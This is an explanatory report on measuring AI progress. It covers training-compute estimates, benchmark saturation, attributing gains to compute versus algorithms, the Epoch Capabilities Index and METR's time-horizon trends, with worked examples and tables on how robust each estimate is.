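# How robust measurements of AI progress are: the pace of progress and its division between compute and algorithms

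## What is measured: the pace of progress and its causes

Researchers who measure AI progress ask how fast AI systems become more capable and what causes the improvement. Developers train new models with more computation than old ones, and they also find better ways to use it. Knowing how much each contributes helps predict what would happen if the growth of computing slowed down, and how soon a small developer can match today's best model.

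To measure the pace of progress, researchers need a capability score and a release date for each model. They usually plot the scores of frontier models (those that were the most capable known at release) against time and take the slope as the rate of progress. This calculation uses no information about how the models were built.

The second question is how much of a gain in capability came from added computation and how much from better use of it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists what such an estimate requires. It needs the same scores and dates, the amount of computation that went into each model, and how capable the later model would have been if its developers had added the computation but kept the old methods. No historical record contains this last item. Ho's example is GPT-4. The data on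 past models do not show how capable it would have been with ten times the computation and the techniques of its day. An attribution is therefore subject to errors in the capability scores, in the compute figures, and in the estimate of this hypothetical model's capability.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) gives them in petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP).

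The training compute figure conventionally covers only the final version of a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it this way. The *Issue Brief* on the subject from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also excludes versions and branches that developers tried and discarded, because the final model does not explicitly contain what those runs produced.

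Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. The first is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it reads in training), and then by six. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applies this rule to hundreds of models. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* page puts at around 30–50% for large runs. Two thousand chips, each with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running for 40 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP,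 close to the first estimate. At 30%, the total would be a quarter lower.

Both methods miss some computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. As Ho's essay for Epoch AI points out, the usual accounts count only the small model's training run, so the small model looks remarkably efficient even though part of the compute behind it is recorded under the large model. Any compute left out of the count will later appear as a gain in efficiency.

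### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks yield a percentage, which can't go below 0 or above 100. On a test that is far too hard, weak and middling models all score near zero. Once several models score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), can no longer distinguish between them. Models may keep improving for years after that, but their scores on the benchmark will barely change.

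*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition of saturation, which requires the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and their scores to be near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models have similar but low scores, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may well widen the gaps again. Whether two scores are distinguishable depends on the size of the test. On a 400-question test, scores of 92% and 90% could differ by chance alone, and the gap would have to be about four points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated.

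Hardly any single test stays informative long enough to show a trend over many years, so researchers use two main alternatives. One is a capability index, which combines many overlapping benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other is a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

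Percentage scores also measure progress poorly even in their middle range, because going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score y into its logit, ln(y/(1−y)). On that scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so gains near the ceiling count for more. Any capability scale involves a similar choice about which gains to treat as equal.

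### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, size and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out a common form:

L = E + A/(N·q_N)^α + B/(D·q_D)^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. The exponents produce diminishing returns. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the last term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) observes that scaling laws of this kind make progress forecastable but also encode those diminishing returns.

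The two remaining symbols, q_N and q_D, stand for how well the developer uses parameters and data. Doubling q_D has the same effect as doubling D, which is the basis for measuring better methods in units of compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and the annual efficiency gain is the factor by which that requirement falls in a year. If the gain is 6×, a developer needs one sixth of the compute a year later to reach the same capability. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. This is the amount of compute the model would have needed with the base year's methods.

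"Algorithmic" is used loosely here. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page groups data quality and training techniques with algorithms, and Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" for that reason. Almost no estimate from historical data can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

The corresponding measure for a single innovation is the compute-equivalent gain, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function f of the number of operations F. If the old method with F operations performs as well as the new method with F/f(F) operations, then f(F) is the gain at that scale. If f is constant, one multiplier fully describes the innovation. If f changes with F, the innovation is a scale-dependent improvement, and a gain measured on small models is little help in estimating the gain on large ones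 unless one also knows how it grows with scale.

### A simple accounting model

Much of the literature on attribution comes down to one line, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, state in this form:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability score and F is its training compute. Log is the natural logarithm, and it reflects the diminishing returns of scaling laws, where each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The compute slope, k, is the rise in score for each unit rise in log F with algorithms and data held fixed, so doubling compute adds 0.69k points and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3k. The term b covers everything else that affects the score.

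Since b is what remains after accounting for compute, it combines several effects. Better algorithms and better data raise it, as do training that targets the benchmarks in the index and extra computation when a model answers, which F leaves out. Errors in F also affect b. Mertens and colleagues use a similar equation but split the remainder into progress that all developers share, a fixed advantage for each developer, and effects specific to a single model.

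The annual efficiency gain follows in two steps. Solve the equation for compute, and reaching a score C takes F = exp((C − b)/k) operations. A year later b has risen by Δb, and the same score takes exp((C − b − Δb)/k). Divide the first by the second and C and b both cancel:

annual efficiency gain = exp(Δb/k)

An example with invented round numbers shows how much the results depend on k. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points in a year while training compute grows fourfold. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so if k is 4, compute accounts for about 5.5 of the 10 points. The other 4.5 points are Δb, and the efficiency gain is exp(4.5/4), or about 3×.

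| Assumed k | Points from compute | Points from everything else (Δb) | Annual efficiency gain | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.0× | 28× |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0× | 12× |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.8× | 7.4× |

The pace is 10 points in every row, even when k changes by a quarter in either direction, while the efficiency gain ranges from under 2× to 7×. This is the basic reason to expect estimates of the pace to be more robust than estimates of its causes.

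Some of the apparent fragility of attribution in this comparison comes from its units, though. In points, the share of "everything else" varies by a factor of 1.9 across the table, but converting it to a multiple of compute involves an exponential, which raises that factor to 3.8. The last column, which multiplies the efficiency gain by the fourfold growth of compute, also varies by a factor of 3.8, so the pace itself is just as uncertain when expressed in effective compute.

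Because C cancels, the formula also assigns the same efficiency gain to weak models and strong ones. Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has reached, would then proceed at the same rate as efficiency at the frontier. That holds only if innovations raise b and leave k unchanged. If new methods instead change the slope from k₀ to k₁ and the remainder from b₀ to b₁, the gain over the old methods at compute F becomes F^(1 − k₀/k₁) × exp((b₁ − b₀)/k₁), which grows with F whenever the new slope is steeper. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but assume that k stays constant because they lack data.

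Compute and methods have improved together, so estimating k from how score rises with compute across all models attributes gains from one to the other. Whitfill adds that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. The estimated effect of compute is too high if the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, and too low if good methods let developers beat competitors with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues instead compare models within families, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so compute is the main difference between them.

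### Converting between units

Some authors report the annual efficiency gain as a yearly factor and others as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. For a yearly factor g and a halving time of T months,

g = 2^(12/T) and T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| Yearly factor | Halving time | Compute still needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 1/4 |
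| 2.8× | 8 months | 1/8 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1/9 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1/36 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1/100 |

The same formulas convert growth into doubling times, for training compute or for time horizons. A few papers give the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, which is Δb/k in the accounting model. A value of 1.1 corresponds to 3× a year, and 1.8 to 6×.

Yearly growth factors multiply, so their ordinary average overstates the pace of progress when they differ. Growth of 2× one year and 8× the next comes to 16×, the same as two years at 4×, although the ordinary average of 2 and 8 is 5. Likewise, the middle of a range from 2× to 18× is 6×, not 10×.

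### What "robust" can mean

Researchers call an estimate robust when it survives a check, and the checks differ a good deal in what they can catch.

The most common robustness check is resampling, which means refitting the trend with part of the data removed to see whether the result changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed random selections of benchmarks from their index 100 times and recalculated the yearly rise each time. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper on the time horizons of models that answer without written-out reasoning, includes trend fits that leave out one model, or one benchmark, at a time. Resampling will expose a trend that depends on a few odd data points, but it won't detect an error common to all the data. For example, if the records leave out the compute behind distilled models, every resample will leave it out too.

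A harder test is to keep the data and change the statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, and they also try a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. For attribution, the equivalent would be to estimate k another way or let it vary with scale. Changing the model can shift absolute levels while leaving the ranking largely intact. When Akhtar and colleagues changed how strongly test size counts in their saturation measure, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of about 0.9), but fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although most moved only to a neighbouring one.

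Agreement between different kinds of evidence is the most persuasive sign that a measurement is robust, provided the evidence really is independent. Anson Ho argues that the rough agreement of several methods on the size of the efficiency gain is probably no coincidence, but he concedes that the methods share weaknesses. The estimates of pre-training progress that he compares all draw on records of existing models. If two studies take their compute figures from the same database and their scores from the same leaderboards, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. A controlled experiment, in which researchers train models with and without a given innovation, needs neither source, so its agreement would count for more, though it covers only the innovations that someone chose to test.

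## Combining many benchmarks into one score

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so researchers have to combine several to put old and new models on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues link benchmarks of different difficulty through models that were evaluated on more than one. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so many current claims about the pace of progress depend on how well this linking works.

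### How the method works

The method gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope saturates after a small gain in capability. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles have ratings just as players do. Psychologists score exams with a very similar formula, called item response theory, but they apply it to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, because question-level results are unavailable for many of them.

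Solving for capability gives C_m = D_b + logit(score)/α_b, using the same logit that Mertens and colleagues apply to benchmark scores. An example with invented numbers shows how two models with no test in common end up on one scale:

| | Easy test P | Hard test Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40% | – |
| Model Y | 90% | 20% |
| Model Z | – | 60% |

Let P have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and assume for now that Q's slope is also 1. X's capability is then logit(0.4), or −0.4, and Y's is 2.2. Y scored 20% on Q, so its capability is 1.4 units below Q's difficulty, which must be 3.6. Z scored 60% on Q, so its capability is 0.4 units above that difficulty, at 4.0, which is 4.4 units above X's. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 2% for X on Q and 98% for Z on P. These are so close to 0% and 100% that neither test alone would have measured the gap between X and Z well.

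This result depends on the slope assumed for Q. If the slope were 2, the same four scores would put Z at 3.1, only 3.5 units ahead of X. Y's results give only one equation for Q's two unknowns, so they can't determine the slope. Results from a second model that took both tests could. If that model scored 75% on P, it should score about 8% on Q with a slope of 1 and 3% with a slope of 2, a difference of a few questions on most tests. Nearly all the available scores on the newest and hardest benchmarks are this low. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are probably somewhat too high.

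The real dataset has 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and the rest from outside sources, whose test setups vary. Ho and colleagues left out models with fewer than four benchmark results and took the highest score when a model had several under different settings. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores (least squares), with a small penalty on large values. The typical prediction error is about 10 percentage points.

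The fit can't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 commonsense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. One unit is then the gain in capability that would raise a model's score on WinoGrande from 50% to 73%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. With WinoGrande's values fixed, the fit estimates 253 numbers from about five times as many benchmark scores.

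### The rate of progress and how well it holds up

Ho and colleagues find that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Frontier scores rise in a roughly straight line over time, and the method does not assume this trend, because the fit uses no release dates.

The best test of this rate was to recompute it 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks.

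Changing the anchor is a much weaker test because, apart from the effect of the penalty on large values, a new anchor only relabels the scale, much like switching from miles to kilometres. Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks, and also tried fixing the scores of two models instead, and the estimated capabilities barely changed. The scores also stayed similar, but with more outliers, when they included models tested on fewer benchmarks.

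Ho and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two versions predicted scores about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the sigmoid. They do not report the yearly rate the straight-line version gives, so this test supports the predictions more than it supports the figure of 0.55.

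Developers may also train their models towards the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into those on which at least one major developer had published a result and those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is between two and three months of progress. Random splits of the same benchmarks often produced gaps as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the difference is not statistically significant. However, with only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of this size. Training towards the reported benchmarks may also raise scores on similar unreported ones. A real advantage on reported benchmarks would inflate the yearly rate of progress only if it grew over time.

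The choice of period affects the estimate more than any of this. The main estimate uses data from 2023 onward. When Ho and colleagues added the sparser results for earlier models, the rate fell by about a quarter, to 0.42 units a year (0.37 to 0.46), which is lower than almost all the results from dropping benchmarks at random. The starting point matters even within the main period. GPT-4 was well above the fitted line when it came out in March 2023, and the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 averages 0.44 units a year. A change in the pace of progress over time would produce differences like these.

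### The index in 2026

Epoch AI now computes the ECI from 41 benchmarks and publishes the code. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points, and the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points a year.

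More recent estimates are slightly higher. Epoch AI put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an apparent break that needs tests of its own. In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separated models by type instead. The frontier of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. The frontier of models without this ability rose by 6. These are some of the models that set records:

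| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between neighbouring models. Claude Fable 5 scored less than a point above the previous record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is far too little to show that it is more capable. Progress over a year is much clearer, because even the bottom of Claude Fable 5's interval is 9 points above GPT-5.

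The trend has also passed a small forecasting test. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 3 September 2026, gave an ECI score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and the model set a new ECI record, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's page on the model gives its score as 167.

According to its guide to the index, Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change even when no one has tested that model again. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159* reported that model's original score, which had risen by 2.7 points by September. GPT-5 nano went from 138.8 in an earlier Epoch AI table to 141.1, and GPT-5 mini from 142.0 to 145.9, although the later table has only one row per model and may use a different reasoning setting. Other scores have hardly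 changed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used scores of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, both within 0.2 points of the September figures.

At 14 points a year, a revision of two to four points equals roughly two to three months of progress. This matters little for a two-year trend but a good deal for a shorter one. For example, over the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the rate is about 13 points a year with the original score and 16 to 17 with the revised one.

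Another widely used composite is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Gringras and Salahshoor studied how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available. They measured the lag mainly in ECI points and used the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, as checks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the frontier, or about nine months of progress at the current rate. They also found that abstracts increasingly draw conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models, and the trend held among papers whose models the Artificial Analysis index covers. That finding is based on the wording of abstracts and doesn't depend on the spacing of the scores, so it is little evidence that the two indices would agree on the pace of progress.

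Composite indexes don't always agree on individual models. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of settings can make a much larger difference. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at its highest reasoning setting and 43 at its lowest.

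Composite indices also have to replace old tests. Zvi's *AI #192* reports that Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index in October 2026. Scores from different versions form a single series only if the company rescores the older models. The linking method is designed to avoid this problem by using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to place the new ones on the scale.

### One number for many skills

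The method assumes that a single number describes a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Two models can have the same score and very different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI warns in its guide that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its field.

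The usual reply is that the single number still predicts most results. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. A January 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reads "Benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains". Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, looked for the main patterns in essentially the same data and found that two explained most of the variation. One was roughly general capability. The other, which he called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

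Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, and that alone would make scores in different fields rise together. The correlation could be much weaker among models released in the same month. The combined score is therefore better suited to describing several years of progress than to choosing between two current models.

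Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to its general index, so a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. Because of this scaling, the indices show which models are unusually good at mathematics but not whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

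Specialisation affects the measured pace of progress mainly through the choice of benchmarks. If developers concentrate on mathematics and coding, and most new benchmarks test those skills, the index will rise faster than a broader measure would. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any evidence. Dropping benchmarks at random can't correct for this kind of bias.

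### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Critics object that the scale has no natural unit. Nothing outside the statistical model behind the ECI guarantees that a point represents the same amount of capability at 100 as at 150.

The spacing between capability scores comes from the curve that Ho and colleagues chose. With the sigmoid, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark counts as three times as much capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while with the straight line the two rises count the same. Yet both versions predict the data about equally well.

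The problem is more general than the choice between these two curves. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and adjusted every benchmark's curve to match, all the predicted scores would stay the same, so no benchmark result could show which version was right. Only the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, differing in position and steepness, rules out the stretched version. Ho and colleagues justify the sigmoid by noting that benchmark scores tend to follow a rough S-curve as compute grows or time passes. This supports the general shape but doesn't determine the exact spacing of the scale.

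The table below shows how much the spacing can matter. One invented scale doubles every five ECI points. The last column is the expected score on an imaginary benchmark with its midpoint at 145.

| Model | Release | ECI | Doubling scale | Imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 16 | 73% |
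| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 90 | 97% |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, but they show different changes in pace after GPT-5. On the ECI, the pace slowed slightly, from about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to about 15 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. On the doubling scale, the yearly gain rose more than sixfold, and on the imaginary benchmark it fell by half.

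Frontier scores on the ECI rise roughly linearly over time, and scores also rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is some evidence for the index's spacing, because the fit uses neither dates nor compute, and an arbitrary scale would be unlikely to line up so simply with both. It is a good reason to use the index to describe and extrapolate trends, but weaker evidence that each point is an equal gain, because other scales produce simple trends too. For example, when Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index would appear as exponential growth in the length of tasks.

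The trend's shape may also depend on which benchmarks researchers create. A test that all current models pass or all fail is of little use, so researchers tend to write tests that separate current models. When reasoning models arrived, tests of multi-step reasoning became more useful for telling models apart. If these newer tests have differently shaped curves from the older ones, the index could speed up or slow down even if the models' rate of improvement stayed the same.

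People's impressions don't settle the question either. In the version of the fit that includes early models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel smaller, but they also say the early models' scores are especially unreliable.

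According to Zvi's *AI #197*, in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using this measure, which has a more natural unit, to track progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A value of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. However, a fall from 8 to 7 need not improve a model's useful abilities as much as a fall from 7 to 6.

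Stretching the scale doesn't change conclusions that depend only on the order of the scores, such as which model leads, when the frontier first passed a given level, and how far one group of models trails another in time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If researchers measure such a lag by comparing when each group reached the same score, it will be the same on every version of the scale.

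Researchers can also estimate efficiency without knowing how much capability a point represents, by comparing the compute behind two models with equal scores. Stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change the accounting model's result, because it multiplies Δb and k by the same factor, which cancels out of exp(Δb/k). But an uneven stretch changes the result if k comes from weak models and Δb from strong ones.

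When researchers express the pace of progress in points, it depends directly on how the scale is spaced. For example, the comparison of 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for the others is between the upper and lower parts of the scale. Any claim that progress is steady, slowing or accelerating also depends on the spacing. The rate of 0.55 units a year is robust to the choice of benchmarks, but dropping benchmarks can't show whether a unit was the same amount of capability in 2025 as in 2023. In this one respect, a well-matched estimate of efficiency is more reliable than the rate of progress.

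## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Time horizons are measured in human working time, a more familiar unit than the Epoch index uses. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The usual version is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

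### From task results to a time horizon

The original suite has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script to do it. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

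METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable human times for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Each AI model then tries every task several times (about eight in the original study), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits one curve to each model's results:

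p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues estimate a benchmark's difficulty from the AI results, while METR takes a task's difficulty from the human times. Solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability:

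t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, which leaves h. At 80% the result is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how this works. In a March analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry gives its 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and his figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The ratio between the two puts β at about 0.6, and the curve then gives these success rates:

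| Task length | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, and none is long enough for the curve to predict that Opus 4.6 would almost always fail. This makes it hard to say how long the model's horizon might be. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every three months or so, that range covers about 11 months of progress.

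According to a January note from METR (2026), a time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work unsupervised, though people often read it that way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that when AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks at the 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

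The level also depends on which people METR times. Its contractors are skilled but new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI models performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A model with a horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times could therefore have a horizon of less than two hours based on maintainers' times.

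A constant factor like this doesn't affect the pace, because dividing every horizon by ten leaves the doubling time the same. But the pace changes if the factor varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easier tasks, which would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

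### How the pace depends on the period and the tasks

To measure the pace, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. In the original study, the horizon of frontier models rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

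Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this trend than in any single horizon, because a suite with many tasks that are easier for AI than their length suggests raises all models' horizons together without changing the slope. METR changed the suite in January 2026, which provided a test of this argument. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to get more long tasks and to fix tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

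| Models included | Original suite | Suite 1.1 | Yearly growth, suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the task suite. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half, while changing the suite cuts the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. A doubling time quoted without its period therefore leaves out the choice that affects it most. The trend since 2024 is also noisier because it is based on fewer models.

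The perfect agreement since 2019 is weaker evidence than it seems because both trends use the same horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not retest these early models on the new suite, and they strongly influence a line that starts in 2019. The errors differed among the models that METR did retest. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which changed the slope of the trend. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

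METR also moved to new software for running the tests, but this had little effect. On the original tasks, the switch changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 56 minutes to 59 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270.

Growth has been rapid, but the shape of the trend is less certain. For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The newer suite's data cover a shorter period. On those data alone, steady exponential growth, accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off fit about equally well, though their forecasts differ widely.

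### The March 2026 correction and other ways to fit the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized large values of the slope β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, whose 50% point is near the end of the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

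This correction is small relative to the trend, because a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about eight times in two years. Losing a third of a doubling at the end of that period would lengthen the doubling time to about 92 days.

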